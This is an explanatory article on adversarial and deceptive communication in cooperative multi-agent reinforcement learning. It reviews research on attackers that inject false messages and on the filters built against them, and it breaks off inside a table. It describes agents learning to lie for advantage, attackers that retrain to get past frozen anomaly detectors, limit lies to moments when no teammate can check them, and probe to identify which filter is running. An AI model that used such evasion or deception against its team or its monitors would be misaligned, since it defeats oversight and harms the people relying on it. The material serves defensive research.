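# Adaptive attackers and defensive communication in multi-agent learning

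## How can one malicious agent harm a team that communicates?

Multi-agent reinforcement learning trains several decision-making programs, called agents, by letting them act in a shared environment and rewarding good outcomes. In *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Amato (2024) defines the cooperative branch of the field by a single reward that all the agents share, so none can gain at another's expense. Such teams often do better when their members exchange messages, because each member observes only part of its surroundings. However, an attacker who controls one member's messages can use them to influence what the others do without tampering with them directly.

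A test problem from Sukhbaatar, Szlam and Fergus (2016), in *Learning Multiagent Communication with Backpropagation*, gives a convenient picture. Cars enter a four-way junction on a grid of 14 by 14 cells, at random times and from all four directions, with at most ten on the grid at once. Each car follows a route that the environment picks for it, and at every time step it either moves one cell forward ("gas") or stays where it is ("brake"). It observes only the block of 3 by 3 cells around it, but it can send a message to every other car. The team's reward at step t is

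r(t) = −10 × (collisions at step t) − 0.01 × (steps since arrival, summed over all cars present).

The team return is the sum of these rewards over a 40-step episode. Most work discounts this sum, so later rewards count slightly less.

A false message can harm the team through either of the two terms. A message that hides a car can cause a crash, which loses the team 10 points. One that invents a car makes others brake unnecessarily, and the delays add up. A single car that stays on the grid for all 40 steps loses the team about 8 points, so two such cars lose it more than a collision does.

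### The formal model

Two cars approaching the same cell from different arms of the junction can see each other only one step before they would meet. This is called partial observability because no agent observes the full state of the environment, so each must act on its own history of observations and actions. The standard model for such a team is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and the agents' current actions.

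Goldman and Zilberstein, in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011), added an explicit language of messages to this model and called the result the Dec-POMDP-Com. In their version each agent acts, observes, and then sends a message that arrives at once. Each agent therefore has two rules to follow. Xue, Qiu and colleagues (2022), in *Mis-spoke or mis-lead*, whose work on false messages is the starting point for much of what follows, use a later form of the same model, in which the two rules are

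a_i ~ p_i( · | h_i, m_in) and m_out ~ v_i( · | h_i, m_in).

Here h_i is the history of agent i and m_in is what it has received from the others. The agent draws its action a_i (gas or brake) from the probabilities given by the action policy p_i, and draws the message m_out that it sends from those given by the message policy v_i. The model also has a set of states, a rule for how joint actions change the state, a rule for what each agent observes, one shared reward, a discount factor, and a communication protocol that combines the outgoing messages into what each agent receives.

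Agents in this model have no reason to deceive each other. Amato cites a result that when messages carry no penalty and arrive instantly and without noise, a team can do no better than to have every agent share its observations at every step. This result assumes that senders are honest. Agents trained only in such a team have never received a deliberately false message, so their action policies have had no chance to learn to discount one.

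Xue and colleagues trace how the false message then affects another agent. The protocol mixes it with the honest messages, and the other agent receives the mixture. That agent estimates the return it can expect from each available action, known as the action's Q-value, and the false input shifts these estimates. If the shift is large enough to give a different action the highest Q-value, the agent chooses wrongly, even though its own policy and sensors are working correctly.

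How much one sender can shift what the other agents receive depends on the protocol. In the network that Sukhbaatar and colleagues proposed, every agent receives the average of the vectors that the others send. With ten cars, each average includes nine vectors, so a sender must change its own vector by nine units to move the average by one. Averaging therefore limits a malicious sender's influence only if the size of its messages is limited. *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an agent that steers by the average of the GPS coordinates it receives, which an attacker can mislead simply by sending extreme coordinates.

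An attack can change a victim's action without doing the team much harm. *Finding the Weakest Link* (Standen, Kim and Szabo, 2026) therefore separates an attack's success (the victim acts differently) from its impact (the team performs worse), because a task often has several solutions of nearly equal value. For example, a car that brakes once needlessly on an empty road adds one step to a trip of about 14. This lowers its team's score by roughly 0.15 points, whereas a collision lowers it by 10.

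### What the attacker can change

In the threat model of Xue and colleagues the attacker takes over a member of the team. The compromised car goes on driving as it always did, and it even goes on computing the message it would honestly have sent. A third, hidden policy takes the car's history, the messages it has received and this honest message, and produces an adversarial vector δ. The car then sends either the sum,

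m_adv = m_out + δ,

or a weighted mixture, m_adv = (1 − ω) m_out + ω δ, with ω between 0 and 1. In the mixture δ is a complete rival message, and ω sets how far it displaces the true one. Xue and colleagues add two assumptions. The honest agents do not know for certain who is malicious, and malicious agents, where there are several, do not communicate or cooperate in their attacks, so as to stay covert. The second assumption is a generous one to the defender. Sun and colleagues drop it and allow attackers to work together.

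Another difference is that their attacker may be an outsider who breaks into the channels and rewrites messages in transit, though the model also covers hacked members and broken sensors. At each step, the attacker can replace up to C of the N − 1 messages that a victim receives with anything it likes, where C is less than half of N − 1. In the junction with ten cars, that means at most four of nine. Sun and colleagues defend the limit by arguing that each channel takes resources to break and that an attacker who changed most of the messages would probably be detected. These reasons make the limit likely, but neither would hold if all the radios shared a single flaw. The limit matters a great deal because it guarantees that honest messages outnumber false ones at every step.

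Other models give no such guarantee. *Robust Communicative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Active Defense* (2023) lets the attacker alter each message with some probability p. If p = 0.2 and the alterations are independent, a car that receives nine messages faces a false majority in only about 2 per cent of steps, but the probability of at least one false majority in a 40-step episode is slightly more than half.

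Who receives the false message also matters. Standen and colleagues distinguish broadcast attacks, which alter what an agent sends to everybody, from single-victim attacks, which alter only what one agent receives. A false broadcast reaches every car, including any close enough to see that it is false. In a single-victim attack, the other cars receive the true message, so they have nothing to dispute. Standen and colleagues classify attacks that inject new messages, rather than altering existing ones, as a separate type.

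Researchers disagree most sharply about how much an attacker should be allowed to change a message. *Adversarial Attacks On Multi-Agent Communication* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) requires that no component of the message change by more than a small amount ε. The limit is meant to keep the attack stealthy, because even an attacker free to send anything may do most harm with a message that nobody can tell from a normal one. Sun and colleagues reply that many stealthy changes are large by this measure, such as replacing one word in a sentence. A car at the junction, for example, might report its cell as a list of zeros with a single one in it, which is how Sukhbaatar and colleagues encode locations. To shift the report by one cell, an attacker must change a one to a zero and a zero to a one. These are the largest changes that any entry allows, yet the resulting report looks normal. A bound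 on size therefore captures stealth reasonably well for the continuous vectors that neural networks exchange, but badly for messages with a fixed vocabulary, so a defence built for small changes may not protect against large changes that look normal.

### What the attacker knows

Tu and colleagues explain the usual distinction between white-box and black-box attackers. A white-box attacker has the victim's neural network, including its weights, and can calculate which change to a message will do the most harm. A black-box attacker lacks the weights, but it can query the system many times and learn from the outputs, or it can train a substitute network and look for messages that fool it, since these may also fool the target.

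Standen and colleagues assume the attacker has full white-box knowledge because they want to study the worst case. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which deals with attacks on observations, defends the same assumption as a security audit that exposes vulnerabilities a weaker test may miss. Xue and colleagues use a black-box attacker instead, calling white-box knowledge too idealistic for many realistic situations.

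The labels "white-box" and "black-box" are less firm than they look, however. The attacker of Xue and colleagues learns by trial and error, with the team's losses as its reward. Sun and colleagues test their defence against a similar learned attacker, which minimises the victim's reward, and they call it white-box because it knows that reward. An attacker that can train against the team for thousands of episodes and observe the reward is formidable, even if it never sees the team's network weights. Anyone comparing two robustness claims should ask whether each attacker had that training and access to the reward before asking whether it was called white-box or black-box.

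### Why false messages are hard to notice

An attacker who controls a car could drive it into the others, but everyone would then know which car to remove. Sun and colleagues observe that an agent whose actions have been altered earns a poor reward itself, which draws attention to it. When the attacker alters only messages, the sender's behaviour stays the same, and it is hard to tell who sent the false message or which messages to trust. Xue and colleagues study only explicit messages for a related reason. Agents can also communicate implicitly, through actions that others observe, but an attacker who uses such actions must often behave bizarrely.

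At the junction, a report of a car's position is most useful to the cars that cannot see that car, so the cars that most need the report cannot check it. If a false report causes a crash, the deceived car is the one that visibly made the mistake. Where the agents have invented their own code in training, as in the system of Sukhbaatar and colleagues, a human supervisor cannot simply read the messages either. The defender's main resource is redundancy. Sun and colleagues note that honest messages usually overlap in content, so a false message may contradict several true ones.

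### Malicious and self-interested agents

In most of this work, the attacker tries to make the team fail. Xue and colleagues have the attacker minimize the expected team return while the defender maximizes it, which makes the contest a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. The attacker in *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* instead tries to increase safety violations while keeping the reward close to normal, so that a monitor watching only the reward raises no alarm. In the junction example, such an attacker would cause near misses, which the reward formula does not count.

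An agent can also deceive its team without aiming to harm it. Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020), in *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, study an agent that maximises its own reward and ignores the other agents' rewards. They argue that manipulative messages emerge when agents compete for limited resources or draw their rewards from a finite pool, and that such an agent "need not be adversarial by design". For example, a self-interested car might report a phantom vehicle so that others brake and it crosses first. Unlike a malicious car, it would not cause a crash that it was part of just because the team would lose enough reward.

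The remedy depends on whether the agent is self-interested or malicious. Removing what a self-interested agent competes for can sometimes stop it, but this will not stop an agent whose aim is the team's failure. A team that holds up against the worst possible messages also holds up against selfish ones, since those can do no more harm than the worst. That guarantee does not extend to movements, though, and Blumenkamp and Prorok replace the agent's whole policy, which controls its movements as well as its messages.

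### Fixed attackers, adaptive attackers and best responses

A fixed attacker follows one policy whatever the defender does, while an adaptive attacker retrains against the current defence. Sun and colleagues use "adaptive" a little more loosely, for any attacker that uses reinforcement learning against the victim to learn its messages, as opposed to one that scrambles messages with a simple rule. The stricter sense is the relevant one for an arms race, because an attacker that stops learning becomes a fixed attacker as soon as the defender changes.

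The adaptive attacker looks for a best response to the team's defence. Let U(ξ, ζ) be the expected team return when attack policy ξ meets defence ζ. The attacker's best response to ζ is the ξ that minimises U, and the defender's best response to ξ is the ζ that maximises it. (Xue and colleagues call the first of these the defender's best response in their text, but their formula takes a minimum over attacks.) A best response is specific to one opponent. Retraining only approximates it, so a damaging attack may exist even if the search finds none.

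Suppose that, as a simple defence, the cars discard any report that places a car more than one cell from its last reported position. Honest cars never move farther than that between reports, so their reports always pass. A fixed attacker that reports random cells loses nearly all its influence. An attacker that retrains can learn to send a true report first, then keep driving while reporting that it has braked. An honest car could have sent each of these reports, yet after three steps the reported position is three cells behind the real one. The defender can compare reports with what nearby cars observe. But visibility at this junction is mutual, so the malicious car can detect exactly when no other car has it in view and limit its false reports to those moments.

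## Why does a working defence fail when the attacker retrains?

Xue and colleagues trained a team, then an attacker against it, then a message filter against that attacker. Next, they froze the filter and retrained the attacker. The filter had restored most of the performance the team lost to the first attack, but the retrained attacker reversed much of that recovery.

### The first attack

The attacker takes over one randomly chosen agent from a team that has finished training. The hidden policy that produces the adversarial vector δ is a small neural network. At each step, the network outputs the mean of a normal distribution, from which the attacker draws δ. The spread of the distribution is fixed, so the attacker keeps trying slightly different messages and can find out which ones do harm.

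It learns by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that improves a policy in small steps. The attacker's reward is the team's reward with the sign reversed, and it maximises

E[ min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A) ] − α E[ (m_out − m_adv)² ].

The ratio ρ is how likely a given δ is under the new policy, divided by how likely it was under the old one. The advantage A measures how much worse the team did after that δ than the attacker had estimated. It equals −r + V(e′) − V(e), where r is the team's reward at that step, and V(e) and V(e′) are the attacker's estimates of its future reward before and after the step. When A is positive, the update makes that δ more likely. Clipping removes any benefit from moving ρ outside 1 ± ε, here 0.5 to 1.5, which keeps each update small.

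The last term, which Xue and colleagues call a constraint, only weakly penalises messages that differ from the honest one. They set α to 0.001, so a squared distance of 100 adds a penalty of only 0.1, whereas preventing a single catch in their hunting game gives the attacker a reward of 10. In their printed examples from a StarCraft run, the altered messages look quite different from the originals.

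In the hunting game, three predators chase six prey on a grid of 7 by 7 cells. Each predator sees only the 3 by 3 cells around it. At least two predators are needed for a catch, which earns the team 10 points. In a harder version, a failed attempt loses half a point. The predators communicate through CommNet, the averaging network of Sukhbaatar and colleagues. Early in the attacker's training, when it is in effect adding random noise, the team's return barely changes. As training continues, the return falls by 40 per cent in the easier version and 33 per cent in the harder one. Xue and colleagues stopped the attack once the return reached a preset level (23 and 20 points, respectively), so a longer attack might have done more damage.

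In the traffic junction task, the agents use TarMAC, in which each receiver weights incoming messages by their relevance to it. On an easy map, with one junction and at most five cars, the attack lowered the success rate from 99.9 to 87.2 per cent.

### The filter

The defence is part of the communication protocol and acts before the protocol combines the messages. An anomaly detector outputs the probability that each message needs repair, and the filter flags the message with that probability and otherwise lets it pass. A reconstructor then replaces each flagged message with an estimate of the honest one.

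The attacker stays frozen while the filter trains. PPO trains the detector to maximise the team's return under attack. Because there are so many possible messages, trial and error alone tends to get stuck, so an extra term in the objective trains the detector to match labels showing which messages the attacker altered. The reconstructor learns to minimise the squared distance between its output and the original message. It also trains on unaltered messages, which it should return unchanged, so that a false alarm from the detector does little damage.

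The experimenters have the labels and the original messages only because they run the attack themselves. A deployed defender would have neither for an attack it had not seen before.

The filter works well against the attacker it trained on. CommNet's return rises back towards its pre-attack level, and the success rate on the easy junction recovers to 96.4 per cent. On a harder map, with four junctions and up to 20 cars, the success rate falls from 94.9 per cent to 88.8 under attack and recovers to 93.2 with the filter. The last two figures have margins of error of 7 and 8 points over five training runs, so this map is weak evidence that either the attack or the defence works.

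Xue and colleagues also disabled each half of the filter in turn. The team could hardly recover when a random message generator replaced the reconstructor. The team also did poorly when the filter repaired a randomly chosen agent's message instead of that of the agent the detector had flagged. In StarCraft teams of four with two malicious members, the complete filter still restored coordination, though it needed much more training. The attackers stayed frozen in all these tests.

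### What the retrained attacker exploits

When Xue and colleagues froze the filter and retrained the attacker, CommNet's return fell again, by about 30 per cent in the easier hunting game and 20 per cent in the harder one. They saw a similar decline in the StarCraft win rate of NDQ, a method that trains agents to communicate as little as possible.

The attacker's algorithm did not have to change. To the attacker, the filter, the protocol and the other agents form a single mechanism that turns a choice of δ into a team reward. If the filter repairs a message, the team does as well as usual and the attacker gains nothing by sending it again. If an altered message gets through and does damage, A is positive and the attacker sends more like it. The attacker can therefore find the gaps in a filter by observing only the team reward. Xue and colleagues write of malicious agents that are "aware of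 the defender", but their attacker does not need to know that a filter exists.

The gaps exist because what the filter learns depends on the first attacker. For altered messages, the guess that minimises the reconstructor's squared error is the average of the honest messages that could lie behind the one it sees:

g(m) = E[ m_out | m_adv = m ].

This average changes with the attack policy, since the same altered message can hide different honest ones under different attacks. The detector's labels have the same weakness. Suppose that a share s of all messages is malicious, that honest messages have probability density p(m), and that the attacker's have density q(m). The best estimate of the probability that message m is malicious is then

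s q(m) / [ s q(m) + (1 − s) p(m) ].

Retraining replaces q with a new density, but the frozen detector still relies on the old one.

Suppose each message is a single number, and an honest agent sends 0 for an empty cell and 1 for an occupied one. The first attacker adds 5 to whatever it should send, which confuses receivers that were not trained on such numbers. A filter trained on this attacker makes no mistakes, because its detector learns to flag anything above 3 and its reconstructor learns to subtract 5. After retraining, the attacker can report an occupied cell as 0, which the detector passes because honest agents often send 0. It can also send 5 for an occupied cell, which the detector flags and the reconstructor changes to 0, so the repair itself produces the false report.

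The reconstructor can recover any of the honest message only because the altered message still carries traces of it. If the attacker adds a predictable δ to the honest message, the reconstructor can subtract it. But the attack network takes the honest message as input when it computes δ, so it could learn a δ that cancels the message and leaves nothing to recover.

A detector that compared messages with each other would be harder to evade. Xue and colleagues' detector reads each message separately, so it doesn't use the overlap between honest reports. But comparison wouldn't always help. In one of their StarCraft tasks, only the Overseer unit knows where the enemy is, so no teammate could contradict it. An attacker could also be more selective than the one Xue and colleagues used. Standen and colleagues, for example, choose which messages to alter, which agent to target and when.

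### How much of the defence survives

The retrained attacker did less damage than the original one (30 and 20 per cent, compared with 40 and 33 per cent), which suggests the frozen filter still gave some protection. The comparison is rough because the first attack ended at a preset level.

An earlier experiment in *Gaussian Process Based Message Filtering for Robust Multi-Agent Cooperation* (Mitchell, Blumenkamp and Prorok, 2020) gives a better measure. Six agents each see a 9-by-9-pixel patch of a 32-by-32-pixel image and must work out whether the image shows an aeroplane or a car. The filter compares their messages using a statistical model of how closely the views of agents at given positions should agree, and gives less weight to messages that do not fit.

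Mitchell and colleagues measured the harm as an increase in the agents' classification loss, which is lower when they classify better. They tested attackers with different amounts of knowledge:

| Attacker | Added loss, filter off | Share removed by the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty (no goal) | 0.024 | 33% |
| Naive (unaware of any filter) | 2.934 | 99.7% |
| Cautious (suspects a filter, so stays within the normal range of messages) | 0.314 | 97.5% |
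| Omniscient (optimised directly against the filter) | 0.174 | 15% |

The drop from 99.7 to 15 per cent shows that a test against an unaware attacker is a poor guide to how the filter performs against an adaptive one. However, the 15 per cent figure understates the filter's value, because the omniscient attacker had to give up most of its strength to get past the filter. It adds a loss of about 0.15 with the filter on, while the best attack without a filter, the naive one, adds 2.934. The filter therefore removes about 95 per cent of the harm when the attacker adapts in both cases.

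That estimate may be too favourable to the defence, since the omniscient attacker was hard to train. Mitchell and colleagues first had to keep its messages close to honest ones, because otherwise it might never have found any that the filter gave much weight. A better search might have found a stronger attack. But a defence that works less well against a retrained attacker can still be much better than none.

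### The advantage of training last

The direction of the second fall in the experiment of Xue and colleagues was predictable. Let U(ξ, ζ) again be the expected team return when attack ξ meets defence ζ. For any attack ξ₀ and defence ζ₀,

min_ξ U(ξ, ζ₀) ≤ U(ξ₀, ζ₀) ≤ max_ζ U(ξ₀, ζ).

The left-hand term is the return after the attacker has found its best response to ζ₀, and the right-hand term is the return after the defender has found its best response to ξ₀. A side that trains against a frozen opponent can keep its old policy if it finds nothing better, so training cannot make its result worse, apart from errors in training and measurement. Only the size of the change is therefore informative. For the same reason, an experiment that ends with the defender's turn will tend to make the defence look good.

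In Blumenkamp and Prorok's main task, six agents explore a grid of 24 by 24 cells, 40 per cent of it blocked by obstacles. An agent earns a point for each cell that it is the first to enter. Each agent sends an encoded version of its observations to the agents in range, which pass the information on. After training a cooperative team, Blumenkamp and Prorok replaced one member with a self-interested agent and trained it for 40 million steps, twice as long as the team had trained, while the others stayed fixed. Finally, they froze the self-interested agent and let the team retrain.

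They repeated this on two other tasks. In split coverage, only the cells in one half of the grid earn points. In path planning, 16 agents must reach separate goals without sharing a cell. The table gives the average return of a cooperative agent before the slash and that of the self-interested agent after it.

| Task | Cooperative team | Self-interested agent, no messages | Self-interested agent, lying | After the team retrains |
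|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 67.1 | 58.6 / 45.5 | 45.6 / 103.7 | 60.8 / 32.9 |
| Split coverage | 52.9 | 47.5 / 27.6 | 34.8 / 90.9 | 50.8 / 10.4 |
| Path planning | 29.1 | 28.0 / 17.8 | 8.9 / 37.7 | 27.1 / 5.6 |

The agent learned these messages, although Xue and colleagues describe them as random noise. Blumenkamp and Prorok trained another network to translate the team's messages back into the observations behind them. The translations showed that the cooperative agents' messages were truthful and the self-interested agent's were false. They also translated the picture of the whole grid that the other agents formed from the messages they received, and the lies had distorted that picture too. This suggests that the false translations didn't appear only because the agent had switched to a code of its own.

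On the coverage task, lying mostly transfers points from the cooperative agents to the liar. The five cooperative agents and the liar together collect about 332 points while it lies, and about 337 after the team has retrained. In path planning, lying gains the agent about 20 points compared with silence but lowers the return of each of the 15 others by about 19, so most of the loss benefits nobody. Blumenkamp and Prorok also ran a control in which the self-interested agent had half of the grid to itself. With nothing to compete for, its messages made no difference to either side's return.

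The team's recovery from 45.6 to 60.8 may be better than it looks. The grid has about 346 free cells, but six agents averaging 67.1 would need 403, so the original average of 67.1 fits a team of five better than one of six. If it does describe five agents, the same total split equally among six would be about 56 each, which the retrained team exceeds.

On all three tasks the self-interested agent earns less than it did when it could not send messages, though in path planning the difference is well within the spread of the results. Ignoring its lies would not obviously explain a drop below that level. The team may have learned how this agent moves and beaten it to the open cells. The team may also have changed how it encodes its own honest messages, so that the agent no longer understood them. Either advantage could disappear if the agent retrained.

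Blumenkamp and Prorok conclude that adversarial communication is "neutralized" when the other agents can adapt. Their experiment supports this only for an attacker that has stopped learning. They left the study of equilibria and simultaneous training of both sides to future work.

### What later experiments add

Both experiments are early results from small simulated games, and later work has tested them only in part. Piazza and Behzadan (2023), in *A Theory of Mind Approach as Test-Time Mitigation Against Emergent Adversarial Communication*, reran the coverage task with Blumenkamp and Prorok's code. They trained the team and the self-interested agent for 6 million steps each, and the agent again gained at the expense of the team's return, so the liar's advantage does not depend on training longer than the team. When they made the agent send correct messages, the team did about as well as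 when the agent sent none, so most of the damage came from the lies rather than the agent's presence.

They also found that a filter can fail even when the attacker doesn't change. A filter fitted to the team's original messages worked until the team retrained against the attacker. Retraining changed the honest messages too, and the filter began to reject them. A team may therefore have to retrain its filter each time it adapts.

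Their own defence has each agent check whether the others' visible actions fit the messages they sent. It kept working after the team retrained, but the self-interested agent was frozen during that retraining and never trained against the defence. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether that agent could learn to make its actions match its lies.

As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published a repeat of the frozen-filter test. The closest experiment is in *Robust Multi-agent Communication Based on Decentralization-Oriented Adversarial Training* (2025), where Ma, Wang and colleagues used Xue and colleagues' filter as a baseline for a rival method. They attacked teams that use T2MAC, a system in which agents learn whom to message. At the traffic junction, a learned attack lowered the success rate from 91.7 to 45.8 per cent, and the filter raised it only to 47.4. In StarCraft, the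 attack lowered the win rate from 81.2 to 27.8 per cent, and the filter raised it to 33.2.

These recoveries are far smaller than those Xue and colleagues reported, but adaptation may not be the reason. Ma and colleagues do not make clear whether the attacker retrained against each defence. The filter did little better against randomly generated messages, raising the junction rate from 43.6 to 49.1 per cent. Without a filter, the random messages did slightly more damage at the junction than the learned attack, which suggests that the learned attacker was well short of a best response.

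*AdvEvo-MARL* (2025) offers a more direct comparison, using agents built on language models. In one of three test settings, the attack success rate was 12 per cent lower against defenders trained with an evolving attacker than against defenders trained with a static one. It was slightly lower in the other two.

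## Do repeated rounds of attack and defence settle, and what does an equilibrium add?

Xue and colleagues retrained their attacker once against a frozen filter. The defender could then retrain, then the attacker again, and so on. These rounds may settle on a filter that no attacker can do much against, or they may cycle indefinitely. It is hard to tell which is happening from the latest round alone.

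### A race that goes round in circles

Suppose a team has two filters, A and B, and an attacker has two attacks, a and b. This example is invented, and so are the team returns for each pairing:

| | Attack a | Attack b |
|---|---|---|
| Filter A | 9 | 3 |
| Filter B | 4 | 8 |

The team starts with filter A. The attacker's best response is b, which lowers the return to 3. The defender retrains and finds B, which raises it to 8. The attacker then switches to a, lowering the return to 4, and the defender goes back to A, raising it to 9. When the attacker returns to b, the return falls to 3 again. Both sides are back where they were after the first attack, and the same four moves will repeat without end.

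Each time the defender retrains, the return rises by 5 points and more than doubles, so anyone who published then could truthfully report a large gain in robustness. But the team only switches between A and B, and an attacker that retrains can hold A to 3 and B to 4. Over a full cycle, the return rises from 3 to 8, falls to 4, rises to 9 and falls back to 3.

*Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) explains when this happens. In a transitive game, every player has a rating, and the result of a match is the difference between the two ratings. Training against any opponent then improves a player's results against all of them. In a cyclic game, such as rock-paper-scissors, a player's losses to some opponents balance its wins against others. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that every symmetric zero-sum game is the sum of a transitive part and a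 cyclic part.

A contest between filters and attacks is asymmetric because the two sides choose from different sets. It becomes symmetric if each contestant chooses both a filter and an attack, and the score is the difference between the returns that the two filters earn. In the example, (A, b) beats (A, a) by 6 points, (B, b) beats (A, b) by 5, (B, a) beats (B, b) by 4, and (A, a) beats (B, a) by 5. These four pairs form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. According to *A-PSRO* (2023), real games usually have both a transitive and a cyclic part, and methods that improve a strategy step by step often stall in the cyclic part.

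A defender can detect a cycle by saving every attack it has met and testing each new filter against all of them. Once it has saved attacks a and b, the tests will show that switching from filter A to filter B gains 5 against b and loses 5 against a.

Few experiments run enough rounds of attack and defence to show whether the two sides cycle. *The Adaptive Arms Race* (Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues, 2023) reports several rounds, though with image classifiers instead of messages. Its defence monitors the images sent to a classifier and gives misleading answers to those that look like part of an attack. One attack had a success rate of 0 per cent against a defence trained on it. Retraining the attack against the frozen defence raised the rate to 30 per cent, and retraining the defence brought it back to 0. When both sides trained at once, the rate ended between 0 and 5 per cent, depending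 on the training settings.

Tsingenopoulos and colleagues take this levelling-off as a sign of equilibrium. It could equally mean that the attacker's search was too narrow to find better attacks, since they tried at most 30 combinations of settings and rewards in each scenario. With a second attack, the runs in which both sides trained at once ended anywhere from 1 to 23 per cent, a wide range for runs that had reached equilibrium.

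### Mixing the two filters

The defender in the invented example can do better by not settling on one filter. Suppose it draws a filter at random before each episode, choosing A with probability p. Its average return is

9p + 4(1 − p) = 4 + 5p against attack a, and

3p + 8(1 − p) = 8 − 5p against attack b.

The defender can count on only the smaller of the two returns. *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point* (Moon, 2026) solves games of this kind with a graph. Each attack is drawn as a straight line, the lower edge of the lines shows the guaranteed return, and the best mixture is the one at that edge's highest point. Here the lines cross at p = 0.4, where both attacks give 6.

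A defender that plays A in 40 per cent of episodes and B in the rest therefore averages 6 against either attack, 2 points more than the better filter guarantees alone. If the attacker plays a with probability q, filter A earns 3 + 6q on average and filter B earns 8 − 4q. At q = 0.5, both earn 6. So the defender can guarantee an average return of at least 6, and the attacker can hold the team to an average of at most 6, which makes 6 the value of the game.

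The value is a fixed benchmark for any defence. Exploitability is how far a defence's worst-case return falls below the value, so it is 3 for filter A and 2 for filter B. Choosing between them by coin toss only approximates the best mixture, but it guarantees a return of 5.5, which reduces exploitability to 0.5.

The guarantee of 6 is an average over many episodes. In a single episode the team may still draw A, meet b and earn 3, which cannot happen with filter B. If a return below 4 meant a fatal crash, the team might reasonably prefer B. The mixture can also earn less than a single filter against a weak opponent. If the attacker always plays a, filter A earns 9 and the mixture earns 6.

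### The general case

Let x be the defender's mixed strategy, which gives filter ζ_i the probability x_i, and let y be the attacker's, which gives attack ξ_j the probability y_j. The expected team return is

U(y, x) = Σ_i Σ_j x_i y_j U(ξ_j, ζ_i).

The defender looks for the x with the best worst case, and the attacker looks for the y that leaves the defender the least. The minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928, states that the two searches arrive at the same number:

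max_x min_y U(y, x) = min_y max_x U(y, x) = v.

This number v is the game value. A pair of strategies (x*, y*) that attains it is a Nash equilibrium, which means that neither side gains by changing its own strategy alone:

U(y*, x) ≤ U(y*, x*) ≤ U(y, x*) for every x and y.

The exploitability of a defence x is v − min_ξ U(ξ, x). Only single attacks need checking, because the average of U over several attacks cannot be lower than its lowest value among them.

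Xue and colleagues give their defender the same max-min objective, but they write it as a maximum over policies. If each policy were a single filter, the answer in the invented example would be 4 and there would be no equilibrium, because in every pairing of one filter with one attack, one side could do better by switching. The objective describes an equilibrium only if the defender may mix policies, and the method they built on it does return a mixture.

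*An Iterative Method of Solving a Game* (Robinson, 1951) states the theorem for games in which each side has a finite number of options. Games with infinitely many options can lack a value. Neural networks have continuous weights in theory, but a computer stores each weight with a limited number of digits, so the number of different networks is finite. The theorem therefore applies, but it doesn't help find the equilibrium among so many networks.

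A game can also have more than one equilibrium. In Moon's example, two players each choose one of two options, and the first player earns 1 for matching the second and 0 otherwise. The value is 1/2, and in the only equilibrium both players choose each option with probability 1/2. If the second player gets a third option that always pays the first player 1/4, the value drops to 1/4, and the first player can then choose its first option with any probability from 1/4 to 3/4. Each of these mixtures guarantees the first player 1/4 and forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy of the opponent. A defender therefore doesn't have to guess which equilibrium the attacker has in mind.

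In practice nobody knows v in advance, so game theorists often measure the duality gap, max_ζ U(y, ζ) − min_ξ U(ξ, x), which requires only a best response to each side. This gap is the sum of the attacker's shortfall and the defender's. For filter A and attack a it is 9 − 3 = 6, and only half of that is the exploitability of A. A small gap therefore shows that the defence is good, but a large one may be due to a weak attack rather than a weak defence.

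### Why the guarantee survives retraining

An equilibrium defence keeps its guarantee when the attacker retrains, because its definition takes the minimum over every attack in the game and retraining only selects another attack from that set. The average return can't fall below v however quickly or slowly the attacker learns, even if it switches attacks every episode or behaves irrationally.

Tsingenopoulos and colleagues write that a side with a fixed policy becomes exploitable, and they conclude that defences must also keep adapting. This is right for filter A or filter B, but the defender can leave the 40/60 mixture unchanged forever, because even the attacker's best response to it leaves the team with 6.

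The guarantee covers only attacks in the model. If someone invents an attack c, the defender has to solve a larger game, and with neural networks the set of policies is never complete. The example also ignores uncertainty about which team member is malicious.

The attacker may know the probabilities, since the worst case already assumes that it picks the best attack against them. But it must not know which filter the defender has drawn. If it did, it would play b against A and a against B, and the return would average 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 4 = 3.6. This is less than the 4 that the defender would get by always using B, even if the attacker knew. The 40/60 mixture remains better than B alone as long as the attacker learns the draw in fewer than five out of six episodes.

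The defender therefore has to draw a filter again for every episode. If it drew once and used that filter for a month, an attacker that retrained during the month would in effect be training against a single filter.

The draw may be hard to keep secret, because the malicious agent is part of the team. In the model of Xue and colleagues, the messages it receives have already been filtered. An attacker could send a few odd messages early in the episode, watch how the others respond, and work out which filter is running. Such probing is itself a policy, so the game and its value have to include it. If the attacker could identify the filter instantly, the value would fall to 4, and the best defence would be B alone.

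### Does it matter who commits first?

The minimax theorem treats the two sides as choosing simultaneously. A real defender usually commits first by deploying a filter, which the attacker then trains against. A game in which one side commits and the other responds is a Stackelberg game.

When each side chooses a single filter or attack, the side that commits first does worse. If the defender commits first, it chooses B and the team earns 4. If the attacker commits first, it chooses b, because b gives the team 8 and a would give it 9. Training last therefore gains the team 4 points.

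With mixtures the advantage disappears. A defender that announces "A with probability 0.4" earns 6, and an attacker that announces "a with probability 0.5" also holds the team to 6. So in a zero-sum game the defender neither loses nor gains by publishing its probabilities. This fits the rule in computer security, which Tsingenopoulos and colleagues also invoke, that a defence should not depend on keeping its mechanism secret. The defender only has to keep secret which action it draws.

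### Training against the whole history

The alternating race fails to reach the equilibrium because each side responds only to its opponent's latest policy. George Brown proposed a procedure, now known as fictitious play, in which each side chooses its best response each round to all of the opponent's past choices, weighted equally. To use the result, the defender draws a filter at random from its own past choices.

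The table shows this procedure in the invented example. The defender starts with A, the two sides take turns, and ties go to A and a.

| Round | Filter added | Share of A in the record | Return the record guarantees | Return the new filter guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 100% | 3.00 | 3 |
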